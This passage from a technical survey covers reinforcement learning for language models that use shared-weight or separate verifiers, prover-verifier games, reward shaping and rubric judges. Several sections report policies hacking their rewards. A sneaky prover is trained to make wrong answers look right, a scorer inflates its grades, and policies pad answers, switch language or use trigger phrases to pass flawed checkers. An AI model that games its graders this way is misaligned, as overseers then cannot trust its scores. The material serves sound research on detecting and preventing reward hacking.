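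The left-hand sum raises the reward by changing the answers, and the right-hand sum raises it by changing the grades for the same answers. The right-hand sum is zero with a separate verifier. When the weights are shared, either change increases the measured reward, and the objective does not favour better answers over more lenient grading. An ordinary policy-gradient update treats each reward as a fixed number, so it omits the right-hand sum. SCMA reintroduces it by training the scorer on the shared reward.

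### Three safeguards and their results

Dash and colleagues added three safeguards:

- **Repeated votes.** The verifier answers each checklist question several times, and an item counts as met only if at least 75% of the votes are yes. This makes the reward less noisy.
- **Training in verification.** The network also earns reward for correct verdicts. Some of the examples have known labels. Others are the policy's recent answers, labelled by the votes when these are clear enough. With eight votes, six or more yeses make a positive example, three or fewer make a negative one, and training ignores the rest.
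- **A penalty on yeses.** If an answer fails at least one item, the penalty lowers the probability of a yes on every item in it that received at least one yes vote.

The known labels matter because the verifier produces the other labels itself, so a verifier that already accepted everything would label every recent answer as a success.

| Verifier | Training steps | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.89% |
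| Policy itself, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Policy itself, known labels, 3 votes, strong penalty | 100 | 74.77% |
| Policy itself, known labels, 3 votes, weaker penalty | 100 | 75.56% |
| Policy itself, recent answers added, 3 votes | 100 | 76.27% |
| Policy itself, recent answers added, 8 votes | 100 | 77.02% |
| Frozen copy of the initial policy | 200 | 73.83% |
| Frozen GPT-OSS-20B | 500 | 84.20% |
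| Frozen GPT-OSS-120B | 500 | 85.00% |
| Program that checks the requirements | 500 | 88.92% |

The best self-verifying run gained about 3 points, or 17 prompts, while runs with separate GPT-OSS verifiers gained 10 to 11 points. Most of that difference seems to come from the GPT-OSS models being better verifiers, not from their separate weights. A frozen copy of the initial policy also had separate weights, and training with it produced no improvement. Training length explains little of the difference, since GPT-OSS-20B had already reached 82.41% by step 200.

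Without safeguards, self-verification did 19 points worse than a frozen verifier of the same initial strength. With safeguards, it did 3 points better. This comparison somewhat favours the safeguards, because they included labelled data and extra votes that the frozen verifier did not have. The run with safeguards also lasted only 100 steps, while the run without them had 400 steps in which to deteriorate, and nobody has shown that the safeguards would keep working for 400 steps.

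### Testing the judge as well as the policy

A falling IFEval score does not show whether the verifier itself got worse. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) tested this directly on models that both generate and interpret images. The reward was how strongly the model favoured "yes" when judging whether its image matched the prompt. In five runs the verifier used the weights being trained, and in five it used the original weights. The design was otherwise the same. No run trained the verifier on its own scores, so the right-hand sum in the equation above was missing in every run.

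Before training, Chen and Pan prepared pairs of good and bad images for the same prompts, then had the judge score them again at every checkpoint. SCMA's results include no such re-rating. The frozen judge ranked the good image above the bad one with a probability of 0.812 throughout, while the shared judge's probability fell to 0.630 (guessing would give 0.5). The shared judge deteriorated purely as a side effect of training the policy on the same weights. SCMA's scorer could deteriorate in the same way and also has a direct incentive to inflate its scores, although results from image models may not carry over to text.

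Scores on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, still fell by 7.6 points with the frozen judge, compared with 9.4 with the shared one. As the policy changed, the frozen judge's correlation with a panel of outside judges dropped from 0.76 to 0.18, which supports Lu and colleagues' criticism of fixed judges. Retraining the judge on its own labels restored some agreement, but less each time, and the peak correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

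To remedy this, Chen and Pan let the judge change with the policy for 250 steps, then froze it and had the outside panel score about one image in 16. They also had the judge score noisy versions of each image, and sent the panel the images whose scores had risen most under a copy of the judge that kept changing. GenEval accuracy rose from 49.5% before training to 60.2%, compared with 56.0% when a separate judge scored every image. A similar arrangement for SCMA would use a frozen scorer's ratings of a small share of the answers to correct the co-trained scorer.

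### Shared weights when no role can inflate the reward

Sharing weights has drawbacks even if the reward is sound. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained teams of models on mathematics and programming. A program checked each team's final answer, and every role received the result as its reward, so no role could raise its reward by grading generously. They trained two versions of each team, one in which all roles shared a single set of trainable weights and one in which each type of role had its own set.

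The table shows accuracy on mathematics at the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps and at the last checkpoint in that period.

| Team and model size | Isolated weights, best → last | Shared weights, best → last |
|---|---|---|
| Solver and evaluator, 1.7B | 57.6% → 56.9% | 50.5% → 48.2% |
| Solver and evaluator, 4B | 75.2% → 75.2% | 65.8% → 65.8% |
| Three voters and an aggregator, 1.7B | 50.9% → 40.7% | 46.5% → 46.5% |
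| Three voters and an aggregator, 4B | 68.1% → 54.9% | 59.4% → 59.4% |
| Planner, three workers and a synthesiser, 4B | 67.9% → 60.0% | 69.6% → 67.0% |

Runs with isolated weights learned faster and usually reached a higher peak, but several then declined. Runs with shared weights look steadier, partly because most ended at or soon after their peak. Each set-up ran only once, so small differences mean little.

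Zeng and colleagues attribute the slow learning under shared weights to the loss, which averages over the tokens of each output. A 40-token verdict therefore counts as much as a 4,000-token solution. On mathematics, the roles that decide the final answer wrote much less than the solvers but accounted for well over their share of the gradient. When the researchers reweighted the loss by output length in the 1.7B voting team, the team made 90% of its gain by step 136 instead of step 281, then declined, as the isolated version had.

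The declines instead occurred because the three voters trained the same weights, which therefore took three optimiser steps for every one that the aggregator took. The voters' outputs became steadily more random after the peak. Merging the three steps into one delayed the decline without slowing learning.

SCMA probably avoids the imbalance in output length, because its helpers copy the whole solution and so write about as much as the policy. But two of the three updates at each step still train the network to segment and score, which the deployed model never does.

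The teams in this study keep all their roles at run time, so an aggregator can make up for weak voters. A training-only design deploys the solver alone, so the relevant figure is the solver's own accuracy. On mathematics, solvers trained in a team were less accurate than the same model trained alone. At step 300, individual 1.7B voters answered 38% of the problems correctly with shared weights and 32% with isolated weights, compared with 50% for the model trained alone. SCMA also scored lower than plain GRPO on GSM8K, but by a much smaller margin.

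## Helpers with a reward of their own

SCMA's scorer can earn more by giving every chunk a 5, because it receives the same reward as the policy. Designers can remove that incentive by rewarding the helper for something else, such as reaching correct verdicts or catching the policy's mistakes. They can also keep the shared reward but restrict the form of the helper's scores, so that it must later subtract whatever it adds.

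### Rewarding accurate verdicts

*RL Tango* (2025) trains two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models with separate weights on mathematics problems with known answers. The policy writes a solution in marked steps. The verifier reads the problem and the solution, but not the known answer. It labels each step correct or incorrect and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. Its reward is

$$R_{\text{verifier}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{verdict matches the answer check}] + 0.8\,R_{\text{format}}$$

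The format reward starts at 1 and falls for each fault in presentation, such as a missing justification for a step.

The policy gets rewards from two sources. A rule gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If the solution has K steps, each one also gets +1/K when the verifier labels it correct and −1/K when it doesn't, so adding steps can't raise the maximum. Tango normalises the two kinds of reward separately within the group and blends the resulting advantages:

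$$A = (1-\alpha)\,A_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,A_{\text{steps}}$$

In the GRPO runs, α decays from 0.1 to 0.001, so the verifier has most of its influence early on. This schedule is meant to limit reward hacking later in training.

The verifier first trains alone for 40 steps, then updates once for every three policy updates. It loses the same reward for a lenient mistake as for a harsh one, so it gains nothing from inflated verdicts. The policy was mostly wrong at first, and the verifier quickly learned to answer "incorrect" every time, the opposite of always-yes collapse. To correct this, training weights right and wrong solutions by the inverse square root of their frequency. With 16 wrong solutions for every right one, each right solution counts four times as much as a wrong one.

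The table shows accuracy after 200 policy updates.

| Test | GRPO | GRPO with Tango |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 74.6% | 81.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 36.9% | 43.9% |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Average of four tests outside mathematics | 57.6% | 61.1% |

Accuracy on AIME 2025 doubled by solving only three more problems. The gain of 34 problems on MATH500 is better evidence, and Tango produced similar gains with two other training algorithms. Tango also matched GRPO's final accuracy after only 60 policy updates, though that count excludes the verifier's own training and the text it writes about every sampled solution.

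### Does a correct verdict require correct steps?

Nothing in the verifier's reward checks its step labels. Suppose a solution has four steps, the third contains a mistake that carries over into the fourth, and the final answer is wrong. The verifier could label the steps in any of these ways:

| Step labels | Verdict | Verifier's reward | Step rewards for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, correct, incorrect, incorrect | Incorrect | 1.8 | +0.25, +0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
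| All incorrect | Incorrect | 1.8 | −0.25 for every step |
| Incorrect, incorrect, correct, correct | Incorrect | 1.8 | −0.25, −0.25, +0.25, +0.25 |

The verifier gets the same reward each time, but the last set of labels penalises the sound steps and rewards the mistake. A verifier could reach the right verdict by solving the problem itself and comparing final answers, and its labels might then mean very little. DeepSeekMath-V2 closed a similar loophole by using a second model to check the flaws its verifier named.

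The labels may still improve, because they are part of the reasoning behind the verdict. Careful labels should lead to more correct verdicts, and training reinforces all the text that led to a correct verdict, including the labels. Results on ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions with annotated errors, partly support this. The benchmark's score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. Tango's verifier averaged 43.9, compared with 32.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a close relative of the model it started from. It beat all the other small models on the two hardest parts of the benchmark. On GSM8K problems, however, it scored 53.1, while a process reward model called Skywork-PRM-7B scored 70.8. At these scores, the verifier still mislabels many solutions.

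The researchers also tracked label accuracy during training on a toy task, joining the last letters of the words in a list, where a program can compute the correct result of every step. As the verdicts became more accurate, so did the labels. But on this task one wrong letter makes the final answer wrong, so steps and verdicts are more closely tied than in most mathematics.

On the same task, the policy did worse with a frozen step verifier, whose labels were inaccurate, than with no step verifier. It made no progress for 20 steps and finished below plain GRPO.

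### Provers that try to fool the verifier

Tango's verifier trains only on mistakes the policy happens to make. In a prover-verifier game, the verifier also faces a model trained to make wrong answers look right. Anil and colleagues proposed the game in 2021 and tested it on toy problems with yes-or-no answers. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to grade-school mathematics with models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family.

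They wanted legible solutions, meaning ones that people can easily check. When they trained a model only for correct answers, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds per solution judged these less accurately and more slowly than the original model's solutions.

In the game, one large network plays two provers, and the prompt sets which one it plays. Both should write solutions that the verifier accepts, but the helpful prover's should be correct and the sneaky prover's incorrect. The verifier is a much smaller model, with a thousandth of the prover's computing power in the main runs. It learns from known answers to score correct solutions higher than incorrect ones.

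In theory, once neither side can improve, the helpful prover's solutions are always correct, and the verifier accepts all of them and rejects every incorrect solution. The proof assumes that the provers can represent any strategy, so it doesn't guarantee this result for real networks.

Each solution's reward depends on V′, its score minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the problem:

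| Solution | Helpful prover's reward | Sneaky prover's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, above-average score | V′ | −V′ |
| Incorrect, above-average score | −V′ | V′ |
| Average or below-average score | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover therefore loses 0.5 for a wrong solution that scores 0.5 above average, but loses 1 for a correct solution that scores below average. Over part of its range, the reward puts persuasion ahead of correctness, which violates a condition of the theory. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that always put correctness first, but the verifier then didn't become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the two provers settled into different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

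In each round, the verifier first trains on solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, and then the provers train against it. Every round restarts from the original weights, so only the verifier's training data changes between rounds.

The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers against them for up to 8,000 steps. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted every attack after the initial round, while those with a thousandth remained exploitable until round 4. Contractors also judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the original model's and were correct much more often.

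Another version had no roles. The prover trained only on the verifier's score until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, and the next verifier learned from the results. This also made verifiers harder to exploit. Contractors judged the solutions no more accurately, but that pilot study had design flaws.

### The cost in accuracy

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover was 60% accurate, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correctness. The helpful prover shares its weights with the sneaky prover, which may explain part of the gap. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, as the same network got better at writing wrong answers. Anyone who deploys the helpful prover also deploys the sneaky one, since they differ only in their prompt.

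The verifier's size also mattered. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover's output was accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though poorly chosen settings could also explain the result. If they are right, using one network as both policy and verifier is especially risky.

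Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by using two models. They trained a solver only for correctness and a translator to rewrite the solver's solution for the verifier while keeping the final answer. The solver answered 57.0% of the problems correctly and the translator 56.9%, while a single prover trained for both goals answered 22.3%. The single prover wrote its solution without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee suggest may be another main reason for its low score. They ran no tests with people, so it is unknown whether people find the translations more legible. The translation also doesn't have to show how the solver reached its answer, and a developer who wants checkable answers has to deploy both models.

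### A judge that looks for the expert's answer

These games need problems with known answers. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, introduced RARO, which needs only examples of expert answers. One Qwen2.5 model plays both the policy and a judge, which they call a critic. The judge sees a question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy. It reasons about them, then picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The rewards on the two mathematics tasks are:

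| Judge's decision | Judge's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

A judge that guesses earns 0.5 on average, so it does better to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. Without ties, the judge would have to guess as the policy approached the expert's level, and the policy's reward would become mostly noise. In one run, the judge's tie rate settled at about 70%.

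SCMA's scorer gains reward when it overrates the policy's text, but RARO's judge loses reward when it prefers the policy's answer. This holds even when the judge and policy share weights, because training applies only the judge's reward to the judge's text and only the policy's reward to the policy's text, so the network gets no reward for favoring its own answers.

This protection depends on neither role being able to change which answer came from the expert. Tango gets similar protection from its known answers, without opposing roles. Opposition lets the judge keep training on whatever currently fools it, without an answer checker.

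However, the rewards aren't completely opposed, because a tie gives the two roles a total of 1.15 and any other decision gives them 1. Neither role trains on the total, but training sometimes ended in permanent ties. When Cai and colleagues removed the judge's reasoning, the judge declared a tie every time and the policy stopped learning.

### Instability in RARO

Opposed training can also cycle through the same tricks. The policy finds a trick that fools the judge, the judge learns to spot it, and the policy moves on to another. The judge then stops seeing the first trick and forgets it, so the trick works again. To prevent this, half of the judge's training examples come from a store of all the policy's past answers. Without the store, the judge's reward fluctuated sharply after about 300 steps, until that judge also declared only ties.

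The table shows what happened when Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model was trained on DeepMath, a large set of mathematics problems.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate networks for policy and judge | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Judge sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Judge doesn't reason first | 35.9% |
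| No store of past answers | 35.4% |

Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the results don't show whether sharing weights helped, though it did no visible harm. On poetry, rewards and test scores oscillated even with every component in place, although the scores rose overall.

### What RARO achieved

The next table compares RARO with the best alternative that doesn't use an answer checker, and with ordinary reinforcement learning that uses one. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24.

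| Task and model size | Before training | Best alternative without a checker | RARO | With a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

RARO beat the other methods that don't use a checker, but scored 3 to 10 points lower than training with one. The DeepMath runs also come close to using an answer key, because the "expert answer" there is the dataset's correct final answer. If the policy's answer matches it, the judge has little basis for telling the two apart and should declare a tie.

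Poetry is a better test of the method's purpose because no program can check a poem. The 7-billion-parameter model's poems beat the human originals in 25.0% of comparisons, compared with 5.9% for a model trained to imitate the originals. GPT-5 decided the winners, so these figures don't measure human readers' preferences.

RARO's main weakness is that it rewards answers for resembling the expert's. If a correct answer is written in an unusual style, the judge can easily tell it from the expert's, and the policy loses reward.

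Keeping the judge after training would also help. When the judge chose among 16 answers at run time, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.8% to 68.4%.

### Bonuses that cancel out

In Tango and RARO, the helper's mistakes can change which answers earn the most reward. Potential-based shaping lets a helper guide the policy without this risk. Reward shaping adds bonuses for progress to the reward for the final result, but poorly chosen bonuses can teach the wrong behavior. In a well-known case from 1998, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in loops instead, collecting the same bonus repeatedly.

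Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which bonuses are safe in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ must have the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Φ is the potential, a function that gives every state a number, and γ is the discount on later rewards. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the potential could be a scorer's rating of how promising that text looks. The policy gets a positive bonus when the rating rises and a negative one when it falls. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus can make a worse policy optimal, unless more is known about the task.

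Suppose the policy writes two three-step answers to the duck problem, one right and one wrong, and rewards are not discounted. The scorer rates the question alone 0.2, and it rates the wrong answer higher than the right one after each of the first two steps. The rating after the final step is always 0.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings: question, step 1, step 2, end | 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.9, 0 |
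| Bonus for step 1 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Bonus for step 2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Bonus for step 3 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Total bonus | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Reward for the final answer | 1 | 0 |
| Total reward | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The right answer still leads by exactly 1, although the scorer consistently preferred the wrong one. Each rating is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only the rating of the question, and that is the same for every answer. With a discount and T steps, the total is

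$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

and it reduces to −Φ(s₀) when the final rating is zero.

If the total never varies, the bonuses can help only through their timing. GRPO with one reward per answer subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels the −0.2, so the shaping has no effect. The bonuses do have an effect when a method credits each step with the rewards that follow it. The bonuses from any step onwards add up to minus the rating just before that step. The rating therefore acts as a baseline, like PPO's value network, and affects how fast the policy learns but not which policy is best.

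Applying the result to language models takes some care. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, bases its bonus on whether a trial answer becomes correct after a tool call. The bonus has the form the theorem requires, but GRPO's normalisation departs from the theorem's assumptions, so *TACO* doesn't claim a full guarantee. *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends keeping the potential fixed during training, because the standard guarantee doesn't directly cover a potential that changes. But *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a later proof that allows changes.

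The two positions are compatible if every rating added to the policy's reward is later subtracted in full. Suppose the scorer rates step 1 at 0.5 when the policy reaches it but at 0.3 when the policy moves on. The policy then keeps 0.2 of reward that should have cancelled. Saving each rating when it is added, and subtracting that same number later, avoids this.

### A helper that learns where to place bonuses

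Somebody still has to choose the potential. In *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners*, Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2023) gave this job to a second agent. Their method, ROSA, calls the policy the Controller and the helper the Shaper. In each state, the Shaper decides whether to turn bonuses on and, if so, chooses a number. The Controller's bonus is

$$\hat{F}_t = a_t - \frac{a_{t-1}}{\gamma}$$

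where a_t is the Shaper's number at time t. The number must be zero whenever the bonuses switch on or off. If the Shaper chooses 0, 2, 3 and 0 with no discount, the bonuses are +2, +1 and −3, which add up to zero.

The Shaper's own reward at each step is

$$R_{\text{Shaper}} = R + \hat{F} - c + L$$

R is the reward from the task, and F̂ counts only while the bonuses are on. The penalty c applies each time the Shaper turns them on, which discourages it from adding bonuses where they make little difference. L rewards the Shaper for leading the Controller to rarely visited states, and it shrinks as the Controller visits those states more often.

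Apart from c and L, the Shaper shares the Controller's reward, much as SCMA's scorer shares the policy's. Larger numbers from the Shaper cancel out, so it can gain only by changing what the Controller does. Mguni and colleagues prove that the Controller's best policy stays the same whatever the Shaper does, even if the Shaper is badly trained.

One of the mazes used to test ROSA had an easily reached goal worth 0.5 and a harder one worth 1. The Shaper learned to put bonuses on the path to the better goal, and the Controller switched to it partway through training. In another maze, a method that rewards novelty drew its agent into a large empty area, which ROSA learned to ignore. ROSA beat the best competing method on a pole-balancing task and the Atari game Gravitar, and matched it on Solaris and Super Mario. When the Shaper had to set bonuses in every state, ROSA needed almost 50,000 more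 steps to reach the same level on one maze. The switching cost needs tuning for each task, and in a test on a simple grid, ROSA worked well only with values between about 0.01 and 0.1.

The experiments don't quite meet the conditions of the proof. Mguni and colleagues used a discount of 0.95 to calculate the bonuses but 0.99 to add up the Controller's rewards. Each of the Shaper's numbers was therefore added at 0.95 of its value and subtracted at 0.99, so about 4% of it didn't cancel. They also clipped rewards to between −1 and 1, which can prevent large bonuses from cancelling.

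### Why a score on a finished answer is different

In the duck example, the bonuses cancelled because the final rating was zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* gives a final value of zero as the only requirement on the potential in tasks that end. A judge that scores finished answers violates this requirement, because the final rating stays in the policy's total reward.

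Suppose the scorer in that example still rated the wrong answer higher, but gave the finished answers 0.7 (right) and 0.95 (wrong) instead of 0. The total bonuses would be +0.5 and +0.75, and the right answer's lead would shrink from 1 to 0.75. If the bonuses were weighted more than four times as heavily, the wrong answer would earn more. Even a small weight changes the objective when two answers are both correct, because the policy then earns the most by always writing the kind that the scorer rates higher.

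*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) claims that a bonus for the quality of a model's reasoning leaves the best policy unchanged. The derivation uses potential-based shaping and sets the potential of the bare question to zero, so the shaping rewards over all the steps add up to the bonus for the finished response. The standard guarantee doesn't apply, because it requires the potential to be zero at the end of the response, which would remove that bonus.

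Setting the final rating to zero would restore the guarantee, but a judge that scores only finished answers would then have no effect. Such a judge can influence training only by changing the objective, which is the reason to use one for tasks that no rule can score.

Bonuses during an answer can change the objective too, unless they have the potential form. Tango's step labels and SCMA's chunk scores don't have that form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can encourage an agent to take longer or put off finishing, and that even a one-time milestone bonus can change which course of action it prefers. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends that designers who use a language model to shape rewards either use the potential form or explain why they need something more general.

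## When a judge's errors become the training target

A policy trained on a judge's scores learns from the judge's mistakes as well as its correct verdicts. Suppose answers to a medical question are scored against a checklist, and one item requires a drug's dose and its main side effect. The judge might tick that item for an answer that gives only the dose. Or it might apply every item correctly, but the checklist might have no item for whether the rest of the answer is true. Training rewards a bad answer in both cases, but a better judge would fix only the first.

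### Wrong verdicts

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two failures separately. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question had its own rubric, and a judge decided which criteria the answer met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met:

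$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the judge credits it and 0 otherwise. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that gets credit for the first and last criteria earns 0.7.

Some training runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training. Any gap between the training reward and the panel's score therefore came from the judge. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in each domain.

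Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share of the judge's newly credited criteria all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credited ten equally weighted criteria and all three members rejected the same four, the share would be 40%.

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

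With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine, so a more capable policy didn't prevent it.

Part of the rise may be arithmetic, because once a policy stops improving, few of its new credits are genuine, and credits that come and go between checkpoints make up more of the total. But the policy also got worse on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, the score reached about 0.32 and stayed there.

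The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, may have been right to give some of the credits that the panel rejected, since it matched human experts' pass-or-fail marks about as well as the panel members did.

Mahmoud and colleagues also had a model sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea, or the right general topic, in place of the specific claim. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the proportions of these causes were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training.

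Running a panel of frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the team looked for a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric. When the policy was trained with the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The weak judge's own score gave no such warning, because it kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

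### Better marks for worse answers

The strong judge mostly applied its rubrics correctly, yet the answers still got worse in ways the rubrics didn't cover. After the medical run with that judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows how the panel's scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed when it judged without rubrics.

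| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that an answer can meet by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Under 9% was on being correct or leaving something out. Rubrics lean this way because they can list facts that a good answer should mention but can't cover every way it might mislead. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became nearly three times as long and contained more false claims.

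A stronger judge reduced the damage. In a comparison across all the runs, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Removing the remaining loss probably requires better rubrics, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this by reweighting the criteria and training again.

The 78.4% figure depends partly on the panel's instructions, which were to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the original model's shorter answers. All the verdicts came from models, and each configuration ran only once.

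### Random errors mostly cancel

A judge that agrees with the panel 92% of the time can still leave a policy worse, but Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reached a more reassuring result in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short Python programs, with unit tests as the reward, and deliberately corrupted the test results. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they reversed every result for the whole group of answers with a fixed probability.

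The first section's group of four answers shows why a policy can survive this. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 gave advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Reversing the rewards reverses the advantages. If this happens 20% of the time, a correct answer has an average advantage of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. In general, with a reversal probability of p,

$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-2p)\,A$$

The average update therefore points in the right direction until p reaches 50%, although it gets smaller. (Clipping complicates this in practice.)

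The results fit the formula. Without noise, the model scored 0.890 on held-out problems, averaged over two late checkpoints. Scores stayed within 1 point of that with up to 20% noise and within about 2 points at 30%, then dropped substantially at 40%. The paper's text makes a weaker claim than its title, because there were only 90 held-out problems. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the difference from the noise-free score ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

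How the errors were distributed also seemed to matter. At 10% noise, the best score was 0.891 when errors reversed whole groups and 0.864 when they reversed individual answers. Reversing one answer's results changes its rank within the group rather than simply flipping the whole update. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

More importantly, Plesner and colleagues sampled the checker's errors anew each time it checked a program. If the checker wrongly accepted a program once, it would probably reject the same program the next time, so the policy couldn't learn to cause the error. They say that these experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

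They also trained against two real judges, each in one run. The judges read each program and predicted whether it would pass the tests. The scores below come from running the tests.

| Source of the reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Qwen judge, 30B | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Qwen judge, 4B | 0.704 | 0.652 |

The model scored 0.487 before training, so even the small judge helped at first. The scores that judge gave then kept rising while the model's true score fell. The other judge was also imperfect, but it was nearly good enough. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs, but more of the programs that the small judge accepted were wrong.

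### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that depend on what the policy writes. The team trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums with several decimal numbers, because a program can compute the exact result. The models got about 20% of the sums right before training and about 90% after training with an accurate checker. The team then built various errors into the checker.

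| Error built into the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay, then recovery |
| Accepts answers that are roughly right | Stuck at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite opening word | Stuck at a lower level |
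| Accepts any answer that names a certain programming language | Collapse to nearly zero |

Wrongly rejecting answers did less harm because the policy could find other correct answers that the checker accepted. When the checker rejected answers in English, the Qwen model answered in Chinese, and OLMo padded its answers with repeated words that confused the language detector. But if a checker rejected every answer on some topic, the policy would have nothing to learn from on that topic.

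A judge that accepts wrong answers lets the policy earn the reward without being right. With the checker that accepted rough answers, nearly every answer got full reward by about step 50. GRPO's advantages then fell to zero, as they do in always-yes collapse.

The two trigger words had different effects because each came with a different way of answering. The polite word usually preceded ordinary working, which remained mostly correct. The name of the programming language led the model to write code and then invent its output, so training reinforced made-up results. The team repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Training collapsed when a phrase was common at the start and appeared mainly in worse-than-average answers. Equally unhelpful phrases that were rare disappeared before they could do much harm.

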